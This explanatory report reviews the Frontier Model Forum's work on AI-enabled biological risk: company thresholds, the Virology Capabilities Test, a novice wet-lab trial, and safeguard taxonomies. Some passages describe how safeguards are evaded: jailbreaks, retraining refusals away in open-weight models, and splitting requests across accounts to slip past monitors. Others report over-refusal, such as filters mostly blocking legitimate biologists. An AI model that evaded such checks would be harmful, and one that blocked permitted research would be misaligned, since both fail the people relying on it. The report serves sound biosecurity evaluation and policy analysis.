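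The moving baseline most benefits companies that are slightly behind the leaders. Their models add little to what rivals already offer, so they can stay below a threshold that the leader's model has crossed. The Forum's membership test admits companies that trail the leader by several months, so its members may be tempted to avoid stronger safeguards this way.

### Attackers with more training

The Frontier Model Forum found that the companies all agreed only on the importance of measuring uplift for low-skilled people. Several companies also had thresholds for more capable attackers. Microsoft and OpenAI considered people with doctoral-level expertise who might develop a new threat, and Anthropic considered state programmes with moderate resources and expert teams. The Forum gives the example of a trained biologist who uses a model to design gene-editing experiments more efficiently and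 produces a dangerous new pathogen.

The argument for starting with novices is that they far outnumber experts and that lack of knowledge is a large part of what holds them back. Most tiered frameworks follow this reasoning and treat help for novices as a nearer danger than new weapons made by experts.

But a model may pass the thresholds in a different order. Specialised biological software is hard to use without training, so an AI system that operates it well may do little for a beginner but help a scientist a great deal. The Frontier Model Forum warned in a July 2026 brief that combining AI agents with biological tools may create capabilities that testers would miss if they examined each alone. A company that tested only novices with a chatbot could overlook these capabilities and conclude that its model was below the shared threshold. OpenAI's "Critical" level does cover such combinations,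 because a model reaches it if, when connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention.

### What evidence decides a case

No single test can show that a model has crossed the threshold, so the Frontier Model Forum advises companies to weigh several kinds of evidence together. It suggests looking at whether a model performs five tasks significantly better than the baseline resources:

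- generating or assessing ideas for a biological threat by expert-level reasoning
- helping to acquire materials and equipment
- helping with design and formulation, for example by troubleshooting protocols
- helping with release or deployment
- carrying out biological research on its own

The Forum recommends ways to test these, including benchmarks and representative laboratory tasks for autonomous research, exercises with biosafety experts for the quality of ideas, and uplift studies for troubleshooting. It does not say how many of the five a model must do well, or which matter most. For example, a model might be excellent at ideas and troubleshooting but no better than a search engine at finding suppliers. One company could decide that troubleshooting is the real obstacle for novices and that the model has crossed the threshold, while another could decide that materials are the obstacle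 and that it has not. Both would have followed the Forum's advice, and the Forum acknowledges that the right combination of evidence is still unclear.

The companies' own policies are no more specific. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, states that the company cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. Anthropic gave up fixed tests in October 2024, saying that they could miss new risks or be too conservative, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. The saturated benchmarks of 2026 show that these are real problems. But without fixed tests, nobody outside the company can check a decision against a rule set before the results were known.

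OpenAI sets performance levels in advance for its automated tests. A low score can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score does not establish that it has. After a high score, OpenAI gathers further evidence, such as expert red-teaming and outside evaluations, and then makes what it calls a holistic judgement. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "alert thresholds" meant to warn that a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment is due.

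OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they had reached it, even without direct evidence. This is the safer default, and it makes the vagueness of "significant" less dangerous. It also makes the label "High" weaker evidence of uplift than it sounds, because a company can apply it even when a wet-lab trial has found no significant uplift.

### How the thresholds have changed since May 2025

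Since the brief came out, the companies have become more alike in how they arrange their thresholds. More of them now separate known weapons from new ones, or add a lower tier that gives earlier warning. But they differ more in how they define the thresholds, including the baselines they use, and in what they commit to do when a model crosses one.

OpenAI's wording has changed the least. The second tier of its 2026 governance framework repeats the "High" threshold almost word for word, including the comparison with 2021, and the third repeats the "Critical" threshold. In June 2025 its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, expected some successors to its o3 model to reach "High" in biology, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI began treating new models as "High" in biology that July.

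The same sentence about novices now appears in both the Preparedness Framework and the governance framework, but the two set very different thresholds for severe harm. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Under the governance framework, the severe harms it has to consider include single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, so more changes are likely.

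Anthropic has changed its policy the most. It has issued six new versions since the Forum's brief, including a complete rewrite in February 2026 that dropped its pledge to pause. It now has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, and one for new ones, CB-2. These thresholds no longer cover nuclear or radiological weapons.

CB-1 covers models that can significantly help people with a basic technical background to create or obtain such weapons and deploy them, where the weapons have serious potential for catastrophic damage. It describes much the same attacker as in 2025, but it no longer includes the comparison with 2023 or the assumption that the attacker has up to a year, and "or deploying" has become "and deploy". Read literally, the threshold is now harder to reach, because a model that helped only with production would no longer qualify. Anthropic has nonetheless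 been cautious in practice. *CB Threat Models*, a set of outside notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company judged CB-1 likely crossed.

CB-2 replaced the threshold for state programmes. A model crosses CB-2 if it can stand in for the scarce experts whose absence is the main barrier to developing a new weapon at least as destructive as COVID-19. The imagined attacker is a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, that would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic does give a baseline for this threshold, a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

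Anthropic adopted the current wording of CB-2 in May 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, the earlier wording concerned help for moderately resourced teams backed by experts, and Anthropic called the change a clarification. It looks like more than a clarification, because a model that greatly speeds up an expert team's work without replacing a world-leading specialist could have met the 2025 threshold but fall short of the new one. The 2025 threshold explicitly included a substantial acceleration of existing processes.

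The companies also differ in how they would respond if a model reached a new-weapons threshold. OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for halting development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic plans to cover a wider range of uses with protections at least as strong as those it already has for CB-1. It recommends stricter measures for the industry, but does not commit to adopting them on its own.

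Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened the definitions of its Critical Capability Levels in September 2025 to focus on the most serious threats. In April 2026 Google added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for risks that appear sooner, including in CBRN. A model at either level needs an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards. A model at a critical level also needs a safety case, a structured argument that the model is acceptably safe. The change brings Google's framework closer to the tiered ones of Microsoft and OpenAI.

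Google also considers rivals' models when deciding whether to release its own. It reasons that if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. This is one of several considerations and applies only after a model has reached a threshold, but it brings back the moving baseline at that later stage. In the invented example, a free rival model at 12% with weak protection would become an argument for releasing a 15% model with weak protection too. Google has a point that refusing scientists achieves little if attackers can switch to another model, but if several companies reason this way, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest.

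Anthropic's current policy permits similar reasoning under tighter conditions. If the company considers the overall risk from AI systems like its own to be high and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to competitors, it must publish its analysis of those competitors. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve.

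Meta replaced the framework that the Forum quoted with an Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which it describes as significantly updated and more rigorous. In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta judged the remaining risks of its Muse Spark language model, including chemical and biological ones, acceptable for use in its Meta AI assistant. It placed a later version, Muse Spark Contemplating, in a band called "moderate or lower risk". By Meta's figures, that version scored 51.9% on the Virology Capabilities Test and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 49.5%, yet OpenAI had been treating its leading models as "High" for months.

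The two labels are compatible because OpenAI's describes what a model could do without safeguards, while Meta's describes the risk that remains once safeguards are in place in a particular product. But a legislator or journalist comparing "High" with "moderate or lower" would naturally assume that Meta's model was less capable, although it did not perform worse on this test.

The Forum's appendix records Amazon's and Microsoft's thresholds only as of May 2025, so any later revision by either company would change the comparison. Other entries are already out of date. For known weapons, Anthropic no longer uses the 2023 comparison that the appendix attributes to it. Meta has replaced its framework, and Google has revised its own twice. The Forum's list of publications up to September 2026 contains no updated comparison.

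## What research has the Forum paid for, and what did it find?

The Frontier Model Forum has helped pay for two benchmarks and one laboratory trial on biological risk. Leading AI models now score far above specialists on the virology benchmark. In the trial, novices with AI did no better at a full sequence of laboratory tasks than novices with only the internet. But only nine of the 153 participants finished the sequence, too few to rule out even a doubling of a novice's chances of finishing. The trial is still more direct evidence than any benchmark of how much AI helps someone with little training do real laboratory work, a question the companies' thresholds leave open.

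### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund, a grant programme for researchers outside the companies, paid for the benchmarks. It started in October 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The Meridian Institute, an American non-profit, administered the fund at first. By June 2025 the Forum was taking enquiries about the grants itself.

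That month the Forum described its biology work in *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*. The Forum did not give the cost of either benchmark, so the announcement does not show what share of the fund went to biology. It presented the laboratory trial separately, as a project it was funding with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics.

A fund of this size can pay for only a little laboratory research. The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions, so its 153 participants could have spent nearly 24,000 hours in it. At a hypothetical $20 an hour, their pay would come to about $480,000. Detecting a doubling from 6% to 12% would take roughly 350 people in each group, and a trial that size would cost about $2.2 million in pay. Equipment, materials and staff would add to both totals.

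### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio used its grant to build the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virus research. The questions combine text with original photographs and microscope images, and a typical task is to work out why an experiment failed. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), its developers' account of a newer AI model, virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, which cover methods that could be used for either medicine or misuse but leave out explicitly hazardous material.

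A question can have several correct answers, and the main score gives no credit for finding only some of them. If a question offered five statements to accept or reject, a guess would be right about 3% of the time. This strict scoring partly explains why the virologists who took the test averaged only 22.1%, even though they could use the internet and answered questions matched to their specialties.

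When SecureBio published the test in April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%, outscoring 94% of the virologists on questions in their own fields. One of the laboratory trial's senior authors recalls this result in a personal post for METR (2026). By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 57.8% or 63.11%, depending on how the testers treated refusals. The best models therefore gained 14 to 19 percentage points on the same test in under a year and a half.

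Different companies may not be reporting scores on the same questions. Beam's developers say the full test has 279 questions, 43 fewer than the Forum announced, and they used only the 107 that need no images. Experts averaged 21.1% on that subset. The full test could be smaller than announced because it was revised or because SecureBio withholds some questions. When two models score a few points apart, the choice of subset could matter more than any difference between the models.

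The VCT is the most widely used product of the Forum's grants. SecureBio makes it available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all report results on it.

### A benchmark organised around an attack

The other grant went to Nemesys Insights, a research company, for a benchmark of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, explain its structure. They start with what an attacker would have to do and work down to the words that the attacker might type. The structure has five levels:

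1. Categories are broad areas of activity, such as producing an agent.
2. Elements are the parts of a category, such as the first small-scale culturing.
3. Tasks are specific activities within an element, such as working out how many people a stage needs.
4. Queries are the questions an attacker might ask in order to complete a task.
5. Prompts are the exact wording that testers give to the model.

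This lets testers add up the results for each task or stage, whereas most benchmarks give one overall score. In an example from Ackerman and colleagues, a model fails 75% of the questions in a benchmark, but the 25% it answers correctly happen to make up fairly complete instructions for one dangerous task. The overall score would be low even though the risk was high. An overall score can also overstate a model's progress. If 20 questions all depend on one underlying piece of knowledge, a model that acquires it will appear to have made 20 improvements.

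Unlike most biological tests, the benchmark also covers less technical parts of an attack, such as choosing a target and avoiding detection, and allows for attackers with different levels of skill. A state laboratory might ask about scaling up production, while a small extremist cell would ask much more basic questions. Ackerman and colleagues consider the small cell more likely to attempt an attack and more likely to benefit from AI. They admit that its questions may be identical to a harmless beginner's, so they are hard to act on, though still useful for measuring danger.

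They also acknowledge a weakness of all such benchmarks. As far as they know, nobody who designs them has ever planned or carried out a biological attack, so the list of tasks is based on past cases and deduction and might not cover an attacker who uses a new method.

The team published the later stages of the work separately. It cut more than 7,000 candidate prompts to 1,010, mostly by removing duplicates and prompts whose answers would give an attacker little more help than ordinary search tools. It then ran the set through a frontier model, had people judge the answers, and concluded that the benchmark was a workable way to assess biosecurity risk quickly. The pilot is evidence that the method can be used, but it did not test whether a high score predicts success in a laboratory, because nobody tried to carry out the model's advice.

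### The wet-lab trial

The trial with Sentinel Bio, which the Forum announced in June 2025, was meant to supply that missing evidence. Novices would attempt a multi-step procedure, with or without AI, in a Biosafety Level 2 laboratory, the second of four containment levels.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the result on 18 February 2026. Its funding statement lists grants from the Forum, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation, which confirms that this is the trial the Forum announced. The design is also the same, except that the Forum had described access to "a leading multimodal AI model", and participants could use every leading model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

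Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Half studied a biological subject, so not all were new to biology. Participants were randomly assigned, 77 to the AI group and 76 to the internet group.

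Participants had to complete five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence:

- measuring small volumes of liquid accurately
- keeping human cells alive through several rounds of growth
- assembling two specified pieces of DNA
- producing a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy
- measuring the amount of RNA in a sample

The middle three formed the core sequence, and the main outcome was the share of people who completed all three. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to find a method, pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work alone. For safety, the researchers kept the tasks separate, so that nobody carried a product from one step to the next.

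The internet group could use search engines, textbooks and YouTube, but the researchers blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search results. The AI group could use the same sources and the models, which the companies supplied without safety classifiers, the filters that detect and stop dangerous conversations. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use AI before being randomly assigned to a group.

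The researchers took good precautions against bias. They registered the design before the trial began and the analysis plan before they knew which participants had used AI. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group they came from. After the trial, the researchers lowered the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure, because they had given participants too little DNA to reach that figure. They did this before learning who was in which group, so they could not have chosen the new threshold to favour either one.

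### What nine successes can show

In the AI group, four of 77 participants (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. If two more people in the AI group had finished, it would have come out ahead. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also notes that one or two lucky participants could swing the result.

The difference was not statistically significant, but a large benefit might not have been either. The AI group would have needed 13 successes to the internet group's five to reach significance on the researchers' chosen test. Even 12 would have fallen short, though that would have more than doubled the success rate. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from 0.24 to 2.62 times the internet group's rate, or from about one success to 13.

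The researchers had expected many more successes. They planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group (about 14 people) and 40.4% of the AI group (about 31) would finish. In a separate survey, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12% (about nine people) and 27% (about 21). At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

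After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pools all five tasks. It accounts for differences in task difficulty and participant skill, and so gets more information from each person. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper limit matches that of the main result by coincidence. If 20 in 100 novices would complete such a task with the internet alone, the central estimate is that 28 would complete it with AI, with an interval from 15 to 52.

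The pooled estimate gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. That is a reasonable basis for suspecting modest uplift, but the researchers devised the analysis after the data came in, and it assumes that the five tasks have enough in common for results on one to improve the estimates for the others. Hong and colleagues suggest that their upper limit of about 2.6 can inform policy. It is useful against claims that the models of mid-2025 made novices ten times as capable. It is much less reassuring about a threshold that depends on the word "significant", because some companies might well call a doubling significant.

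### Results for single tasks

The separate tasks were secondary outcomes. The counts in the table were calculated from the rates Hong and colleagues report. A ratio above 1 favours the AI group.

| Task | Internet group (of 76) | AI group (of 77) | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 59 | 63 | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing cells | 42 | 53 | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
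| Assembling DNA | 14 | 12 | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a virus | 9 | 14 | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 5 | 8 | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5 | 4 | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

The AI group did better at four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference in success rate on that task was significant, with 51 of 64 succeeding in the AI group and 40 of 64 in the internet group. The researchers did not adjust for testing several tasks, so this one significant result is weak evidence by itself.

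The results for partial progress were more consistent. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group reached the step. AI seems to have helped people start tasks, for example by telling them what a procedure involved and which materials to request, but it helped less with finishing them. A real attacker might have more than the trial's eight weeks. Someone who got halfway in that time could get further in a year, but the trial cannot show whether they would.

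Participants did not find the models especially useful. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between the second week and the eighth, the AI group became less convinced that the models had helped them, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped. Participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. Looking at the cells is an important part of that task, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of them to a model.

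### Novices answering questions on a computer

Novices gained far more from AI in a study that came out the same month and involved no laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on a set of *in silico* (computer-based) biology benchmarks that included the VCT. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and over 17% with it. The study describes the AI users as 4.16 times more accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. The ratio of the accuracies is closer to 3.5.

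These results differ greatly from those of the laboratory trial. Out of 100 questions, a novice with AI would answer about 12 more correctly. On one coding exercise in the computer study, the average score rose from 0.167 to 0.778. Out of 100 novices in the laboratory, AI might have helped no extra people finish the core sequence, or it might have helped ten.

Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. A person answering a question can copy a good answer from a model, but a person growing cells has to carry out the instructions. In many of the computer tests, a model working alone did better than the novices using it, so novices missed some of the available help even when the task involved no physical work. The computer study also found no benefit on its long-form virology test, where the internet group scored 0.582 and the AI group 0.534. This suggests that novices stop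 benefiting on long tasks, whether or not they are in a laboratory, but one test is weak evidence.

The two results are therefore compatible. Hong and colleagues argue that benchmarks may overestimate how useful AI is to untrained people, and that their own study may underestimate what people with more practice using AI could achieve.

### Poor skills or poor advice?

One explanation for the laboratory result is that the novices lacked tacit knowledge, in which case better models would not help much. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tested this explanation for SecureBio and RAND by going back to the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They concentrated on DNA assembly, the only task in which the AI group did worse.

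To complete that task, participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list, which takes reading and reasoning, and then join them at the bench. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the correct materials, but only 12 of them (21%) succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces and then used those, so poor manual skill may not explain their failures. Only 29 people had both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt, so the success rate at the bench could have been as high as 41% (12 of 29).

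This makes the models partly responsible, since they often gave wrong advice. The 41% is probably too high an estimate for everyone, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Even so, about half of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials went wrong before their laboratory skill could affect the outcome.

Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They expect that a new trial might find more uplift. This is plausible, but they based it on checking the models' advice, and no new group of novices has followed that advice in a laboratory.

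Other SecureBio scientists go further. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that biosecurity professionals rely too much on attackers' lack of laboratory experience, because some routes to harm require only basic skills. The trial gives them some support. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard because people usually learn the techniques from a teacher, yet 42 of the 76 people in the internet group managed it without AI or a teacher. But only nine people in that group produced the virus, despite eight weeks of free access to a fully equipped laboratory, which also gives some support to the opposing view.

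### Whether there is a newer trial

There does not appear to have been a second study of novices, although press coverage in September 2026 could give that impression. Hindustan Times' *AI is already changing biology and medicine, but guardrails are necessary* describes a study in which Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to design whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria and cannot infect people. Of 285 designs, 16 worked. Researchers did the laboratory work, and the AI was a specialised model trained on DNA, so the study shows what a biological AI tool can do for experts.

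The other widely read article that month, in The Irish Times, covers the companies' testing and safeguards and reports no new trial either. It quotes the Stanford microbiologist David Relman as saying that scientists do not yet agree on how much risk AI poses in biology. A different Hindustan Times article reported that nine of 153 novices had finished the core tasks, which combines the four and the five in Hong and colleagues' trial. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described uplift studies of more advanced models as future work.

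The only large laboratory trial therefore tested models that the companies have since replaced several times. Participants used OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and got access to GPT-5 only in about the last two weeks of the trial. The rise in VCT scores suggests that current models would give better advice, but it would take another trial to measure how much that advice would help people in the laboratory.

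### Industry money and independence

The trial's funders advised on parts of its design but had no authority over it, according to Hong and colleagues. The acknowledgements also thank 15 employees of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI for help with designing and running the study. These companies are all six of the Forum's members, and three of them made the products tested.

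Some of that help was probably necessary, because outside researchers cannot switch off a company's safety classifiers, and with them on, the trial might have measured how often the models refused. But the Forum's interest also shaped the question. The trial tested people with little training, the group covered by the threshold that Forum members had agreed on. The Forum has not funded a comparable published trial with trained biologists, who might gain more from AI than beginners do.

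The advisory board had the power to block publication. It weighed the ethical risks of publishing and authorised the release. In 2025 the Forum had called this board independent, but the Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on it, and the ten members whom Hong and colleagues thank include Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director. A board that includes a funder's executive director is not independent of that funder in the usual sense. Most of the members came from elsewhere, and one vote in ten is not a veto. But Hong and colleagues do not explain how the board made decisions, so an outsider cannot tell whether a single objection could have delayed the paper.

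The null result appeared less than six months after the last session. This counts only slightly in the Forum's favour, because a finding that AI did not significantly help novices makes the companies' products look safer. The result was more awkward for the biosecurity specialists who had warned of the danger, and perhaps for the Forum's biology programme, which depends on the risk being serious.

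The VCT is a stronger example. SecureBio published its finding that OpenAI's o3 outperformed nearly all virologists in their own specialties, even though the result was uncomfortable for OpenAI, one of the fund's original donors. However, the result was only a test score and included no pathogen or method.

A more alarming laboratory result would have faced a harder review. If 25 people in the AI group had finished the core sequence, compared with five in the internet group, the board would have had a legitimate reason to hesitate, since the paper might show attackers that AI works and which steps it helps with. A null result would have passed easily under the same rule. Over many studies, the published record could therefore become more reassuring than the full evidence, even if every reviewer acted in good faith. Funders could reduce this bias by committing, before a trial starts, to publish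 both groups' success rates, whatever they are, and to let the board withhold only technical detail.

The field is also small, and the same organisations appear in several roles. SecureBio received a grant from the AI Safety Fund and tests models before release. One of its staff sat on the committee that decided which participants had attended enough of the trial, and SecureBio then reanalysed the trial's data. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang, the lead author of the computer study, worked at the AI company Scale AI when the study came out and has been at OpenAI since June, according to Hindustan Times. None of this shows that anyone changed a finding, but it does mean that most people with the relevant expertise have ties to the companies.

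Industry money is becoming more important in this research. In autumn 2026, the UK set up a public AI Biosecurity Lab, which Hindustan Times describes as the first of its kind in the world. Its tasks include making sure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon. The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million, which would be two-thirds of the total if they pay it in full.

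## Which safeguards do the Forum's briefs describe, and who would provide them?

The Frontier Model Forum has listed 21 measures that could make it harder to use an AI model to create a biological weapon. AI developers can apply 15 of them to their own models and services. The other six depend on DNA manufacturers, laboratories, equipment suppliers and governments. The Forum considers both sets of measures necessary but does not recommend a particular combination.

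The list of 15 safeguards comes from the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025). The members' safety frameworks already named general techniques, such as refusals and monitoring, but did not specify which suit biology. The brief covers severe misuse by people with ordinary access to a model, so it leaves out model theft. It also leaves out ways to protect the safeguards from jailbreaks, although a good jailbreak can defeat several of them.

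### Five kinds of safeguard

The Forum groups the measures by what they do. Capability limitation keeps dangerous knowledge out of a model. For example, before training a model, the developer can filter the text it will learn from, using keyword lists or automated classifiers to remove documents such as detailed protocols for engineering pathogens. A jailbreak cannot extract knowledge the model never learned. But the Forum admits that the same knowledge helps with vaccines, that developers struggle to find all the dangerous material without damaging the model's useful knowledge of biology, and that a model may work out something dangerous from harmless pieces of information.

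Behavioural alignment shapes what a model will say. In refusal training, developers give the model examples of refusals to imitate, or reward the answers that human raters prefer. The model keeps its knowledge, so a user who can retrain it on a small set of harmful examples can undo the training, and a jailbreak can bypass it without retraining.

Detection and intervention happen while people use the model. Typically, a second AI system reads each request and answer and blocks the dangerous ones. The Forum concedes that an attacker can split a request into harmless-looking steps or spread it over several accounts, and that the filters may block many legitimate scientists. It also says that refusing a malicious user outright may lead them to vary their approach, making the misuse harder to detect. A company might therefore replace some refusals with monitoring.

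Access control determines who can use which capabilities. User verification means checking a person's real identity before unlocking certain functions. It makes users accountable and may deter some of them from misuse. But it is inconvenient, reduces privacy, and excludes legitimate anonymous users, and criminals can steal identities.

The last group, which the Forum calls supporting ecosystem mitigations, consists of defences that other organisations run and that AI companies can support. One is DNA synthesis screening, in which manufacturers check orders against databases of dangerous sequences. An AI company could contribute by sharing what it knows about misuse or helping to build better screening software. The databases are incomplete, however, and in July 2025 the Forum noted that no law required screening, so not every manufacturer did it.

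### What the companies had in common

The Forum marked each of the 15 technical measures as appearing in all of its members' frameworks, in some of them, or only as an experiment or proposal. Two measures have elements common to every framework. The table lists the parts of refusal training separately because the Forum marked them differently.

| Standing in July 2025 | Measures |
|---|---|
| In every member's framework | Refusal training by example and by human feedback; automated monitoring of requests and answers |
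| In some members' frameworks | Data filtering; unlearning (removing knowledge after training); training on feedback from other AI systems; custom-built classifiers; monitoring of accounts over time; staged release; blocking users in sanctioned countries |
| Experimental or proposed | Distillation (building a narrower model from a larger one); teaching the model false information about dangerous procedures; training on jailbreak attempts; opening some capabilities only to verified researchers; secretly slowing or degrading answers to suspicious users; user verification; limits on the model's use of biological tools |

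The marks record what companies had written down, so they are weak evidence of what the companies did and don't show whether the safeguards worked. They are also inconsistent in at least one place. The Forum marks training on jailbreak attempts as experimental only, although it mentions in a footnote that OpenAI's framework specifies it, while it marks unlearning as both experimental and present in some frameworks.

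Both of the shared measures depend on the company running the model on its own computers. Anyone who downloads a model's published weights (its learned parameters) can train away the refusals and run the model without the monitoring. The measures that members shared in 2025 therefore offered little protection for open-weight models.

The Forum did not recommend a particular combination of safeguards because, it said, researchers were still working out how to measure resistance to new kinds of attack. It did advise companies to use several layers of safeguards, choose them to fit specific threat scenarios, and verify that they work. That is sound advice, but an outsider could not show that a company had failed to follow it, because the Forum set neither a minimum number of layers nor a test for them.

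### Verified access since 2025

Access control has changed the most since the brief came out. The Forum had classed user verification as experimental. According to The Irish Times, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had trusted-access programmes, which vet users before giving them advanced capabilities, by September 2026.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced a model for biologists and drug developers that only approved organisations could use. OpenAI offered it to business customers in the United States from April and to eligible organisations worldwide from September, then released a new version, GPT-Rosalind-6, on 30 October. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that this version has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI changed only which questions the model answers and who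 may use it.

The effect shows up in OpenAI's 60 know-how questions, where Astra's refusals had made its score hard to interpret. Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4%. Without credit for refusals, Astra scored 63.3% and GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3%. The two models have identical weights, so most of that difference comes from questions Astra could have answered but refused. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 85.0%, so its real ability on this test is probably close to the human experts' 80%.

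In the Forum's terms, OpenAI relaxed behavioural alignment and relied more on access control. This makes sense for a vaccine laboratory, which gets fewer pointless refusals, but it also makes an approved account more valuable to an attacker and the vetting more important.

OpenAI has a second, less permissive tier for organisations that want to use its ordinary models for biology. The terms in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* require a verifiable identity, proof of affiliation and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. Customers must also confirm that they have controls against misuse by insiders, name a person to oversee the access, and report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI can demand more documents or end the access at any time. The terms do not mention inspections, so much of this depends on what customers say about themselves, and a careless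 laboratory might give the same answers as a careful one.

Vetting is also weakest against people whose credentials are genuine. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that the company had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. The case supports the Forum's view that access control needs to be backed by monitoring. But the public account comes from Anthropic, and "could support" leaves open whether the scientists intended harm.

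Monitoring has had the side effect that the Forum predicted. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% because too many of them were false positives. The company kept blocking dual-use work such as virology and toxicology, so biologists who needed virology answers still had to get them elsewhere. If Anthropic was right about the false positives, the earlier filters had mostly stopped people who posed no danger.

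Outside testers have begun to measure this balance, which the Forum had considered too unsettled to judge. SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark has 542 prompts in three tiers: topics so dangerous that companies should restrict them, risky topics that verified researchers should be able to discuss, and ordinary biology that should be open to everyone. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and answered 99% of the safe ones, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. The best models refused more than 90% of the high-risk prompts, which SecureBio attributes to their combination of refusal training and separate filters. The benchmark does not measure how well a model resists someone who keeps rephrasing a question for a week.

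Refusal rates can also change after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) followed models from ten developers for a month. Most scores stayed flat, but in early November the share of benign prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. A company's system card describes the safeguards at launch, so a government or customer relying on it could be wrong about the product a few weeks later.

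### Three reasons for defences outside AI companies

The Forum gives three reasons why safeguards inside AI companies are not enough. It argues that layers of imperfect protection work best when they fail independently, that dangerous capabilities will spread to cheaper models without safeguards, and that current technical measures are weak, especially for open-weight models.

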